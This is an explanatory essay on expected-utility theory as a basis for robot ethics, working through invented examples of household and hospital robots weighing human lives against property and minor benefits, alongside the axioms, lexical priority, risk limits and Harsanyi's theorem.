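# Expected-utility theory as a basis for robot ethics: weighing human lives against property and minor goods

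## How a robot that maximises expected utility chooses

Expected-utility theory is an account of how to choose when the outcomes of one's choices are uncertain. An agent that follows it (a person, a firm or a machine) gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is, multiplies each number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option and chooses the option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which means choosing well given the ends one already has.

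Many robots use the same calculation. They have to act on uncertain information, often quickly, and a computer can work with a single total for each option. This becomes difficult when the outcomes include a death or an injury alongside a scratched door, a late parcel or a cold cup of tea, because the theory requires a number for each of them on one scale. It is disputed whether a robot's ethical decisions can rest on such numbers, and readers need to know fairly exactly what the theory assumes to follow the dispute.

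### A spilled drink and a vase

Suppose a household robot is carrying a vase to its shelf when it detects a spilled drink on the kitchen floor. It can put the vase down on a crowded worktop and wipe the floor at once, or it can shelve the vase first and wipe the floor a minute later. By then the drink will have stained the wood, and somebody may have slipped.

An outcome is a complete description of the results of a choice that matter to the chooser. A utility function assigns each outcome one real number, higher for outcomes the chooser prefers. The probabilities depend on the option, since nobody can slip on a floor the robot has already wiped. All the numbers in the table are invented.

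| Option | Outcome | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe at once | Clean floor, vase whole | 0.9 | 0 |
| Wipe at once | Clean floor, vase broken | 0.1 | −20 |
| Shelve the vase first | Stained floor, nobody hurt | 0.999 | −1 |
| Shelve the vase first | Stained floor, a person falls | 0.001 | −3,000 |

The expected utility of an option A is the sum

$$EU(A)=\sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent takes A, and $U(o)$ is the utility of $o$. For the robot this gives

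$$EU(\text{wipe at once}) = 0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times (-20) = -2$$

$$EU(\text{shelve first}) = 0.999 \times (-1) + 0.001 \times (-3{,}000) = -3.999$$

so it wipes the floor at once and accepts a one-in-ten chance of breaking the vase.

Fairly small changes reverse the choice. The robot would shelve the vase first if the chance of a fall were below about 1 in 3,000, or if the chance stayed at 1 in 1,000 but the designer had scored the fall at −500, which would bring the total for shelving the vase to about −1.5. Since −500 is still far below the score for a broken vase, a robot can rank the outcomes exactly as most people would, with the person ahead of the vase and the vase ahead of the floor, and still shelve the vase before dealing with the puddle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives an example in which the choice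 also changes while the ranking stays the same. A walker facing a 60% chance of rain would most like to be dry without an umbrella, next to be dry with one, and least of all to be wet. If the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, the walker should take the umbrella, but if they are 8, 4 and 2, the walker should leave it at home.

The numbers also fix an exchange rate, the amount of one good that an agent's choices treat as equal to a unit of another. A vase that is certain to break scores −20. So does a gamble with a 1-in-150 chance of the fall and otherwise a clean floor and a whole vase. A robot with this utility function is indifferent between them, whether or not its designer ever thought about the matter. (It does not follow that 150 broken vases are as bad as one fall. A house with 150 broken vases is a further outcome and needs a number of its own.)

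The robot can also choose to gather information before it acts, and the formula covers that choice. Suppose it got the 1-in-1,000 chance of a fall by multiplying two guesses, a 5% chance that someone walks into the kitchen in the next minute and a 2% chance that a person who does so slips. A hallway camera would show the robot whether anyone is coming. It could then shelve the vase first if the hallway is empty (−1) and wipe at once if it is not (−2). The expected utility of looking first is 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−2) = −1.05, which is better than the −2 of wiping without looking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the British statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that an expected-utility maximiser will always seek free evidence that may bear on its decision, provided that it revises its probabilities by the standard Bayesian rule.

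### Why the sum, and what the axioms prove

A robot could combine the numbers in other ways. For example, it could choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule that decision theorists call maximin. A robot following this rule would wipe the floor at once even if the vase were sure to break and the chance of a fall were one in a billion.

One defence of the expected-utility sum appeals to the long run. Over many independent repetitions of a gamble, the average utility per trial is overwhelmingly likely to be close to the expected utility. This is a shaky defence of how people should choose, because people choose a career or a spouse a few times at most, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility objects. It looks stronger for robots. A manufacturer may have 10,000 of them facing the same kind of spill. If they all wipe immediately, about 1,000 vases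 break and nobody falls, while if they all shelve the vase first, 10,000 floors stain and about ten people fall. But the argument assumes that the thousandth broken vase matters as much as the first. It also depends on having the right probabilities, and robots with the same software will all make the same mistake. If people slip ten times as often as the programmers thought, they do so in every kitchen, and repetition does not average out the error.

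Long-run arguments have lost some of their following, and the more influential defence starts from preferences. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent with preferences among lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. They laid down four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
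- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's preferences, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B to the agent.
- Independence: an agent that likes A at least as much as B still does so when the same chance of some third outcome C dilutes both.

Their theorem is that preferences obey the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Critics object to continuity when one outcome is a death, to completeness and transitivity when the options are very different, and to independence when it seems to leave no room for fairness or caution.

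The proof shows where the utilities come from. Set the utility of the robot's best outcome (clean floor, whole vase) at 1 and that of its worst (the fall) at 0. By continuity, some gamble between those two is exactly as good to the robot as the broken vase. If that gamble has a 149-in-150 chance of the best outcome, the broken vase has a utility of 149/150. The same method gives the stained floor a utility of 2,999/3,000. By independence, the robot can replace each outcome with its matching gamble without changing how much it values the option. Every option is then equivalent to some chance of the best outcome and the remaining chance of the worst. Wiping at once is equivalent to a 1-in-1,500 chance of the fall, and shelving the vase first to a 1-in-750 chance, so the robot prefers wiping at once to shelving the vase first.

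Multiplying these fractions by 3,000 and then subtracting 3,000 gives the figures in the table, so both sets of numbers carry the same information. The theorem determines a utility function except for its zero point and unit, which can be chosen freely. Temperature scales have the same freedom, which is why one can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. The figure −3,000 therefore has no meaning by itself, but ratios of utility differences do. The difference between the best outcome and the fall is 150 times the difference between the best outcome and the broken vase on every permissible scale.

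The theorem shows only that one can describe an agent with orderly preferences as maximising expected utility. Several philosophers, among them Lyle Zynda, have replied that one can also describe the same agent as having different degrees of belief and following a different rule. This worry has little force for a robot whose designer typed in the utilities, because the numbers are in the code and the preferences follow from them. But an observer of a system that learned its behaviour from data may have only its choices to go on.

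Von Neumann and Morgenstern also took the probabilities as given, as they are at a roulette table, but the probability of slipping in a kitchen is not given in this way. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences. His agent chooses among acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world, such as whether it rains. If the agent would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if a coin lands heads, it must think rain more likely than heads. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, they determine a single probability function and a utility function that is again unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

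Savage's result requires a very large stock of acts. For every outcome, there has to be an act that produces it in every state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility gives the odd example of an act that brings total bliss for everyone, even in states where a meteor has wiped out the human race. An engineer will more likely take a robot's probabilities from sensor models and accident records. Savage's result still matters for robots because it implies that a machine whose choices satisfy his axioms behaves as if it had a definite set of probabilities, even if nobody wrote them down.

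### Consistency, welfare and money

The axioms do not specify what an agent should want. A robot that scored the broken vase at −3,000 and the fall at −20 would satisfy all four of them, and would consistently protect the vase at the residents' expense. The axioms do not require selfishness either. Someone who would rather die than let his child die can also maximise expected utility.

Utilitarianism is a moral theory on which an act is right if it produces the greatest total welfare, counting everyone. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, its classic proponents, used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness, and expected-utility theory's use of the same word causes much confusion. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (Burton, Koenig and colleagues, 2017) calls utilitarianism the foundation for the idea that rationality means maximising expected utility,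 although it also notes that classic utilitarianism attaches no probabilities to outcomes. The claim has some historical basis, but the two theories are logically separate, as becomes clear when a robot has to add up the utilities of different people.

Suppose a care robot can help either Alice or Bob first. Going first is worth 3 units to Alice on the scale that represents her preferences and 4 units to Bob on his, so the sum favours Bob. But Alice's unit is arbitrary. If all her numbers were doubled, they would still represent the same choices, but the sum would favour her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory illustrates the problem with two people who rank three holidays in the same order and would accept the same gambles among them, although one would love the best holiday and the other would only find it the least bad. A utilitarian robot therefore needs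 a further assumption about how to compare people, which the axioms do not supply.

It also matters what utility measures. Most decision theorists today take it to measure preference. A robot's utility function then represents somebody's preferences, and one has to ask whether they are the owner's, the manufacturer's or the public's. The philosopher John Broome takes utility to measure what is objectively better. On his reading, the function is a theory of the good, and the designer can get it wrong.

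An outcome's utility can differ from its value in money. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli considered a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, on sale for 9,000. The average payout is 10,000, yet he thought it sensible for a rich man to buy the ticket but not for a pauper, because each further ducat is worth less to a person who already has many. Bernoulli took utility to grow with the logarithm of wealth. On that assumption, a man who owns 10,000 ducats should refuse, since buying the ticket would be as good to him as having only about 4,600 for certain. A man who owns a million should buy it, for a gain equivalent to some 950 ducats. The same issue arises when a robot has to value a vase, since one that cost €20 may be the only thing a resident still has from her mother. A designer can score outcomes in euros, but the theory allows many other utility functions.

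### Ranking without measuring

Assigning utilities to two outcomes treats them as commensurable, meaning that they can be measured on one common numerical scale. This is a stronger condition than being comparable, which requires only that they can be ranked in some respect. Mohs' scale of mineral hardness, for example, is just a ranking. Topaz scores 8 and talc 1 because topaz scratches talc, but any other numbers in the same order would do equally well, so the scale doesn't show how much harder topaz is.

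Writers use "incommensurable" inconsistently. Andersson and Hsieh's *Incommensurable Values* (2021) distinguishes it from "incomparable". Liberty and equality may be incommensurable because they do not reduce to a common measure, while studying law and studying philosophy may be incomparable because neither seems at least as good as the other. One version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* likewise reserves "incommensurable" for the lack of a cardinal scale, on which distances have a meaning. Another version applies the word, roughly, where neither of two things is better than the other. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013), Ruth Chang complains that the word covers "a jumble of loosely related ideas".

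Ranking a person's safety above a vase, without specifying by how much, is enough if the robot knows for certain what each option will lead to. It is not enough in the kitchen example, where the outcomes are uncertain. The robot wipes the floor first if a fall has a utility of −3,000 but shelves the vase first if a fall has a utility of −500, even though the ranking is the same in both cases. One could add a rule that any chance of harm to a person outweighs any damage to a vase, but this would violate the continuity axiom. An agent that obeys all four axioms has a real-number utility for every outcome, so it can rank any two outcomes and treats none, including death, as infinitely bad.

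### The rule for machines

Good, who proved the result about free evidence, described an ultra-intelligent machine in 1965 as one that would far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. He conjectured that such a machine would accept the maximisation of expected utility as its principle. This conjecture is about how the machine would reason, and it leaves open what the machine would value.

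The teaching of artificial intelligence comes close to defining rationality by this rule. Burton and colleagues describe rationality as selecting the actions that maximise expected utility, where utility represents the agent's preferences over states of the world. Calling a robot rational in this sense implies no moral approval, and the term applies even to the robot that guards the crockery. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld (2022), in *Digital Optimization, Utilitarianism, and AI*, add that applications of robotics typically rely on calculations of this kind. They describe two "setscrews" that the engineer can adjust, one for the valuation of outcomes and one for the probabilities, from which the choice is then calculated.

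They think a robot built this way goes wrong however one adjusts it. Doctors must do everything they can for a badly injured young motorcyclist, even if his death would free organs that could save other patients. A judge may not convict a man he believes innocent, even if the conviction would deter many crimes. A person may give up something now for a larger benefit later, because it is the same person's life, but on their view one person's gain cannot make up for another's loss. They object to any rule that judges decisions by consequences alone, whether it counts happiness, profit or the preservation of nature.

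A defender of expected utility can reply that outcomes are complete descriptions. "Several patients live because the doctors let a young man die for his organs" is a different outcome from "several patients live", and a designer can give it a much lower number. The formalism allows this, but if the description of an outcome may include whatever matters to the agent, then almost any pattern of choices maximises expected utility under some assignment of numbers, and the theory stops being a standard that anyone could fail to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory discusses this problem at some length. For a robot, somebody also has to decide in advance which facts about how an outcome came about should count, and how heavily, and the axioms don't determine either.

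A robot that may harm people raises two questions. The first is whether a human life may be assigned a utility that is a finite multiple of the utilities assigned to vases and delays. The second is whether, if so, the robot should choose by expected utility alone or first apply a hard constraint, a rule that removes some options before it compares any utilities. One can accept finite utilities for lives, because a robot that moves among people always puts them at some small risk, and still deny that a higher total could ever justify sacrificing one person for others. Anyone who rejects finite utilities for lives needs another way to decide what the robot in the kitchen should do about a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fall.

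## A life against property: the rescue robot and its battery

A robot that revives people needs power, so preserving its battery can conflict with treating its patients. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) use such a conflict in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* to argue that a utility function is not enough to make a robot behave acceptably.

The imaginary robot looks after up to three hospital patients in separate rooms. Driving uses energy in proportion to the distance, and once the robot starts to recharge, it cannot stop until the battery is full. When a patient calls, the robot has only probabilities for what the task might be, from fetching water to resuscitation. Patients cannot mark calls as urgent, because they would be tempted to mark all of them. At each call, the robot either answers or recharges.

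A designer can award a robot points for completed tasks and deduct points for a flat battery. If a rescue adds more points than a flat battery deducts, human life seems to come before equipment. But suppose the robot is in a room with a patient who needs resuscitation now. It has enough power to resuscitate the patient but not to drive back to the charger afterwards, and it estimates that other patients will probably need resuscitation later.

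Suppose a rescue scores 1,000 and a flat battery −10, and a full charge would allow 1.5 later rescues on average. Reviving the patient scores 1,000 − 10 = 990 and leaves the robot stranded. Recharging scores 1.5 × 1,000 = 1,500, so the robot leaves the patient to recharge. Raising the value of a life does not change this decision, because the value of the later rescues rises by the same factor. At 1,000,000 per rescue, the totals are 999,990 and 1,500,000. The battery matters almost entirely because of the people the robot could save with a full charge, rather than for its value as equipment.

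Baum and colleagues claim that one can construct such a situation for any assignment of utilities. A defender of utilities can add a penalty for leaving a dying patient, say −2,000. Recharging then comes to −500, so the robot stays. But it would leave again if it expected three later rescues, and a larger penalty only raises the number of expected rescues needed to make it leave.

So the mathematical claim holds if the penalty is finite and the number of later rescues is unlimited. It is less clear that the robot would then be acting wrongly. With a penalty of −100,000, it would stay unless it expected more than a hundred later rescues. A ward with three patients will hardly ever produce that situation, and if it did, many people would want the robot to recharge. Showing that every utility function goes wrong somewhere requires a duty to the patient in the room that holds no matter how many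 others will die. Baum and colleagues say only that at least some ethicists would agree that the robot ought not to recharge.

Baum and colleagues offer a different reason to readers who disagree. People who saw the robot leave a dying patient to recharge would not trust it, and a hospital robot is of little use without trust. This is an argument from consequences, and they concede that a full moral agent might include such effects in its utilities, but they deny that today's robots are full moral agents. The robot could also lose trust by staying to help, since the families of patients who died an hour later, while its battery was flat, would have a complaint too.

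Their remedy is a set of hard constraints, which they call a "deontic filter". If the task is urgent, the robot must answer the call. If the task is minor and the robot could not complete it and still reach the charger, it must recharge. In all other cases, the robot takes whichever of the two options has the higher expected utility. The rule about minor tasks also makes the original conflict rarer, because the robot no longer drains its battery fetching water. Speith (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability*, still defines machine ethics as the search for formal constraints on what systems may do.

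Hibbard (2015) takes the opposite view in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that utility functions can express the preferences that rules define and also settle what to do when rules conflict. The filter does have trouble with conflicts. If two patients need resuscitation at once, and equally ranked rules forbid leaving either one, the filter rejects every option and the robot stops. But Hibbard's claim concerns complete and transitive preferences among outcomes, and when the options are uncertain, the robot's preferences must also satisfy independence and continuity.

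### What continuity requires

The battery case is a conflict between some lives and others. A plain conflict between a life and property would arise if the robot could save its battery from permanent damage only by hurrying along a busy corridor, where it might knock down a frail patient. Let an ordinary day with an undamaged battery score 0, a ruined battery −1, a patient's death −1,000,000, and the rescue of a patient who would otherwise have died 1,000,000.

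If A is better than B and B better than C, continuity requires a break-even probability $p$ at which B is exactly as good as a gamble that gives A with probability $p$ and C otherwise. For an agent that maximises expected utility, it is

$$p=\frac{U(B)-U(C)}{U(A)-U(C)}$$

If A is the rescue, B the undamaged battery and C the death, then $p$ = 1/2. The robot is indifferent between keeping its battery intact and a gamble with even odds of saving a patient or losing one. This is strange, but both outcomes of the gamble at least involve a life. The axiom is harder to accept when A is barely better than B. If A is the undamaged battery, B the ruined one and C the death, then $p$ = 0.999999. The robot will hurry along the corridor to save its battery whenever the chance of killing someone is below one in a million. A score of −1,000,000,000 for the death lowers that limit to one in a billion, but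 no finite score lowers it to zero.

In *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson discusses an old textbook example with the same structure, in which B is a very good life, A is a marginally better one and C is your death. Many people feel that no chance of the marginal improvement, however high, is worth any risk of dying. The usual reply is that they take such risks every day, for example when they go back across the street for a dropped £5 note, although a car might kill them.

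Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, do not think this reply settles the matter. Continuity is supposed to be a requirement on every rational agent, and the fact that most people accept such risks does not show that a person who refuses them is unreasonable. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also consider someone who refuses repeatedly. Over a lifetime, this person forgoes many small gains, which add up to a large one, to avoid a total risk that may still be tiny. They answer that a single refusal can be reasonable even if a policy of refusing would not be.

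That answer is little help to a robot's designer. A person can decline to cross a street on a particular afternoon, but a designer has to choose a rule that thousands of machines will apply many times a day. The appeal to everyday risks is therefore stronger for robots than for people. A robot that refused every risk of death for a small gain could do almost nothing that people want robots for, though this doesn't show that continuity is a law of reason.

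The philosopher Larry Temkin argued that keeping continuity for minor matters and dropping it only for death is harder than it looks. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found a flaw in his proof and supplied a better one. Applied to injuries, their proof uses five outcomes, each worse than the one before: no injury, a bruise, a broken wrist, a broken hip and death. Suppose that a bruise is as good as a gamble with a 0.9 chance of no injury and a 0.1 chance of a broken wrist. Suppose also, with the same odds for simplicity, that a broken wrist is as good as a gamble between a bruise and a broken hip, and a broken hip is as good as a gamble between a broken wrist and death. Replacing the broken wrist in the first gamble with its equivalent gamble, and then the broken hip with its own, shows that a certain bruise is as good as a gamble that gives no injury at best and carries a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in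 1,000 chance of death.

So anyone who accepts each small trade, and is willing to swap equally good things inside a gamble, has accepted some risk of death to avoid a bruise. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suspect that the problem lies in the small trades. They compare the argument to the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Stefánsson reaches much the same result without the independence axiom, and avoids that result by letting the small trades stop at a boundary around catastrophic outcomes. He would still allow gambles across the boundary for a large enough improvement, because he finds refusing them all too extreme. For a robot, the boundary might lie between a broken hip and death, although a broken hip can kill a frail patient.

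### Utilities as ordered lists

Someone who drops continuity can still use expected utilities. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but perhaps not continuity, we can represent them by giving each outcome a finite list of numbers instead of a single number. The agent works out the expected value of each entry and chooses the option with the higher first entry. If the first entries are equal, it compares the second, and so on. When each list has only one entry, this is the ordinary theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, restate Hausner's theorem and extend it to machines that make a series of decisions.

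A ranking of this kind gives the first value lexical priority over the second, meaning that any gain in the first outweighs every possible gain in the second. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their second letter only when their first letters are the same.

Shakerinava and colleagues derive a list with two entries from an axiom they call "Safety First". Under this axiom, one outcome is so bad that adding any chance of it to a safe option makes that option worse than every other safe option. This breaks continuity, because a gamble between the undamaged battery and a death is worse than a ruined battery at any positive chance of death and better at zero chance, so no probability makes the two equally good. They assign the terrible outcome the list (−1, 0) and each safe outcome a list of 0 followed by its ordinary utility, so the expected first entry is minus the probability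 of the terrible outcome.

In this version of the corridor example, the robot has a third option. It can wait and then use a slow charger, which only partly damages the battery. The last column shows the ordinary expected utility, with a death valued at −1,000,000.

| Option | Chance of a death | Ordered list | Single total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry to the fast charger | 3 in 10 million | (−0.0000003, 0) | −0.3 |
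| Wait and let the battery fail | 2 in 10 million | (−0.0000002, −1) | −1.2 |
| Wait, then use the slow charger | 2 in 10 million | (−0.0000002, −0.4) | −0.6 |

A robot that maximises the single total hurries, while one that uses the lists rejects hurrying because of the extra 1 in 10 million risk. The two remaining options are equally safe, and from these it chooses the slow charger. It would still refuse to hurry if a warehouse full of batteries were at stake instead of one.

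The tie in the table occurs because I invented all the figures and did not round them. Real estimates of risk are almost never exactly equal.

A robot's sensors and accident statistics will nearly always make one option look slightly safer than the rest, so the first entry, risk to life, settles the choice and the second almost never affects it. Every movement among people carries some risk of a death. If standing in its dock is the least risky option, the robot will stay there, however much useful work it could do elsewhere.

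Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show why a coarser scale does not solve this. Even if the first entry can only be 1 for life or 0 for death, the expected value of a gamble can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so a difference of one part in a billion still outweighs everything else. Shakerinava and colleagues themselves say that such lists suit only goals that cannot be traded off, and that these may be uncommon in practice. They add that ordinary single-number rewards may be enough for a specific task in a known, fixed environment. In a three-patient ward, for example, a large penalty for abandoning a patient might be enough.

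Under lexical priority, the robot in the battery case would also leave its patient to recharge if the first entry counts expected deaths, because recharging prevents 1.5 of them, compared with one for staying.

### Probability limits and hard constraints

An obvious fix is to ignore very small risks. The designer sets a limit on the probability of a death, rules out every option that exceeds it and lets the robot maximise expected utility among the rest. Some approaches to self-driving cars use such a limit. The limit lets the robot move but stops it from taking a large risk for convenience.

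Shakerinava and colleagues compare the approaches using a robot that has to get past a dangerous area. A robot with a finite penalty for risk cuts through part of the area to save distance, while one with lexical priority goes all the way round. A robot with a risk limit of zero also goes round, but a higher limit may let it cut through. Their diagram includes a completely safe path, which a hospital corridor doesn't have. There, a limit of zero would rule out every option, whereas a robot with lexical priority would still choose the least dangerous one.

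A limit above zero also has odd effects. Suppose the limit is one in a million per trip, and the fast corridor carries a risk of 1.5 in a million and the slow one 0.5. The robot must take the slow corridor. But if there is an even chance that a nurse will cancel the trip before it starts, the overall risk of planning to use the fast corridor falls to 0.75 in a million, and the robot now prefers it. This violates independence, since a cancelled trip is the same whichever corridor the robot had planned to use. The robot can also meet the limit by tossing a coin between the corridors, which brings the average risk to exactly one in a million. Shakerinava and colleagues note that agents under such constraints may need to randomise for this reason, while those with lexical priority never do.

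Small risks also add up. A robot that makes 1,000 movements a day, each with a 0.9-in-a-million chance of killing someone, never breaks the limit. But over a year it has about a 28% chance of killing at least one person, and a fleet of 10,000 such robots would kill more than 3,000 people. A designer could also evade the limit by dividing a forbidden trip with a risk of 5 in a million into ten stages with a risk of 0.5 in a million each.

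The limit could instead cover the robot's whole working life. If the lifetime limit were a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, the same robot would reach it on its second day and could then do nothing, not even drive to a patient in cardiac arrest. A higher limit would keep it running for longer, but to choose that limit the designer has to decide how much risk of death the robot's useful work justifies. This decision sets an exchange rate between lives and other goods, which the limit was supposed to avoid.

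Rules about what the robot does, such as never leaving a patient who needs resuscitation, avoid some of these problems, but the robot must still know which situation it is in. The filter of Baum and colleagues requires it to know whether a call is urgent, which it does not know in their hospital example. They therefore have the robot weigh reasons instead. Each rule gets a number for its importance, which the robot multiplies by the probability that the rule applies. It then adds the resulting support for each option to that option's expected utility. If the rule about emergencies has an importance of 100 and the rule about saving power has 10, a call with a 5% chance of being an emergency gives 5 points for answering and up to 9.5 for recharging. The robot then recharges unless the expected utilities reverse this.

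Baum and colleagues admit that nobody could then verify that the robot will always attempt a rescue when there is the slightest hope, because their constraint is now one term in a sum. Giving emergencies infinite weight would restore the guarantee, but the robot would have to answer every call with any chance of being urgent, including hundreds that turn out to be about a glass of water. For very dangerous systems, such as autonomous weapons, Baum and colleagues would let the filter override everything else and accept that the system may sometimes be unable to act.

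A hard constraint works best when it covers a situation that the robot can recognise with confidence. For example, a rule could require the robot to treat any cardiac arrest it detects. Designers would still have to decide how sure the robot must be, but the rule would seldom apply, would leave the ordinary risks of moving about to expected utility, and would address the worry that a robot might abandon a dying patient.

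### A child and a painting

All of these proposals assume that one can tell which goods belong with lives and which with property. An example from the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, puts this in doubt. A building is on fire, with a child in one room and a Picasso painting in another, and you can save only one. According to the BBC's *What’s the best way for Zuckerberg to give away his billions?*, MacAskill argued that it would be perfectly good to save the painting, sell it and spend the money on anti-malarial nets, which would save far more lives.

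Suppose that the painting sells for €10 million and that nets save one life for every €5,000 (both figures are invented). Selling the painting could then save 2,000 lives, much as the battery's charge could power later rescues. Lexical priority for lives does not protect the child, because those 2,000 lives also count in the first entry. If the money is certain to go to nets, a rule meant to place life above all property ranks any object that sells for more than €5,000 above the child.

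The money might not go to nets, since the robot's owner could keep the painting. *Questions for Will MacAskill’s fireside chat in EAGxAPAC this weekend* includes a reader's version of the example in which the rescuer may keep it. But with 2,000 lives at stake, saving the painting still has the higher expected utility if there is more than a 1-in-2,000 chance that the owner sells it and donates the money. Whether the robot saves the child would then depend on its estimate of the owner's generosity, which seems like the wrong basis for the decision.

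The same reader asks whether MacAskill meant that people have a duty to save the painting or only that saving it would be morally better, since he says elsewhere that effective altruism does not require anyone to violate moral constraints. If he meant only that it would be better, his view is compatible with a robot that must save the child. Giles Fraser, a priest and philosopher, opposed MacAskill in the debate. According to *Intelligence Squared Debates Effective Altruism*, Fraser's main point was that we are people, not algorithms, and that our personal attachments matter.

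A robot runs on algorithms and need not have attachments, but its designer can still require it to bring out any person it can reach before it touches an object. This rule protects the child because it puts the people in the building first, whatever the objects would sell for. If MacAskill is right about the nets, the rule also leads to more deaths whenever somebody would have sold the painting and donated the money.

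## A life against many minor benefits

MacAskill's burning building case has lives at stake on both sides, because the money from the painting buys malaria nets. Adding up utilities can also favour leaving someone to suffer or die if enough other people each gain only a small comfort.

The American philosopher Thomas Scanlon described a well-known case of this kind in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is mashed, and he is getting extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match with an hour left. His injury will not get worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they should free him now, however many people are watching. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes the passage and doubts, at least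 half in jest, that most people would agree. One of Bertram's readers objected more seriously that the rescue would spare Jones a harm while the viewers would only miss a benefit, so the case may show only that harms matter more than benefits.

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, discusses a case with harms on both sides, in which a vast number of people have fairly minor headaches that will last another hour unless somebody kills an innocent person. In a second version, which requires no killing, Fred has the only cure for an outbreak of headaches in the next town and is hurrying to catch the only train that will get him there in time. He passes a baby drowning in a pond and could easily save her, but he would miss the train.

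The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the most extreme case, a choice between torturing one person for fifty years and having 3^^^3 people each get a speck of dust in one eye, just big enough to notice before they blink it away. The number 3^^^3 is an exponential tower of 3s more than seven trillion layers tall. Yudkowsky argued for choosing the torture, and the question is still debated. *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) also defends choosing the torture.

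### A million and one headaches

Suppose that a delivery robot is running Fred's errand. Its designer has scored a headache at −1 and a death at −1,000,000, and 1,000,001 people in the next town have headaches. The robot is certain to save the baby if it stops and certain to catch the train if it does not. Then

$$EU(\text{stop}) = 1{,}000{,}001 \times (-1) = -1{,}000{,}001$$

$$EU(\text{go on}) = -1{,}000{,}000$$

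so the robot catches the train and the baby drowns. If the designer had scored the death at −1,000,000,000, the robot would have stopped, but it would still have gone on for a billion and one headaches. Fewer headaches are enough if the rescue might fail. With an even chance of saving the baby, the robot goes on for 500,001.

This sum relies on the premise that a million and one headaches are a million and one times as bad as one, which is not one of the four axioms. Expected-utility theory assigns a number to each complete outcome. "A million and one people have headaches and nobody dies" is one outcome, and a designer can score it at −10 without violating any axiom. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, a 2012 defence of the axioms, allows an agent to care about any feature of the world. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, accepts both that one should weight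 harms by their probability and that two separate occurrences of a harm are exactly twice as bad as one, but he lists these as different claims. A commenter on *Moral categories and consequentialism* likewise denies that Scanlon's case is an objection to consequentialism as such. Consequentialism holds that the rightness of an act depends on how good its results are, which does not require adding up small pleasures.

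### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that adding does follow if one combines expected-utility theory with an assumption about unanimity. Applied to a robot, his assumptions are:

- Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so each person $i$ has a utility function $u_i$.
- The robot's preferences among the same lotteries also satisfy the axioms, so the robot has a utility function $W$.
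- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the robot.

The conclusion is that the robot's utility for any outcome $o$ is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant:

$$W(o)=\sum_i a_i\,u_i(o)+b$$

A case with two people shows why. Alice and Bob each care only about whether they themselves get a headache. In the first lottery, a coin decides which of them gets one. In the second, a coin decides whether both of them do or neither does. Each has a one-in-two chance of a headache either way, so both are indifferent, and by the third assumption the robot is too. If the outcome without headaches scores 0, then

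$$\tfrac12 W(\text{Alice})+\tfrac12 W(\text{Bob})=\tfrac12 W(\text{both})+\tfrac12\times 0$$

and so $W(\text{both})=W(\text{Alice})+W(\text{Bob})$. The second headache adds as much to the total as it would have done if it had been the only one. One can repeat the argument with a third person, a fourth and so on.

The general proof has the same structure. By the third assumption, the robot's score for a lottery can depend only on each person's expected utility. Tossing a fair coin between two lotteries gives each person the average of their two expected utilities and the robot the average of its two scores. Only a weighted sum of the people's expected utilities, plus a constant, preserves averages in this way.

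The theorem does not determine the weights on people's utilities. The weights are positive if the robot also prefers any lottery that is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Making them equal requires impartiality and a way to compare one person's utilities with another's, which the axioms do not supply. Given both, the figure of a million comes from people's own attitudes to risk. If each person would accept up to a one-in-a-million chance of death to get rid of a headache, then death is a million times as bad for them as a headache, and a million and one headaches outweigh one death.

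An opponent has to reject at least one assumption. Someone who drops continuity from the first can give preventing death lexical priority over preventing headaches, but few people have such preferences. The economist Peter Diamond attacked the second assumption because its independence condition seems to leave no room for fairness.

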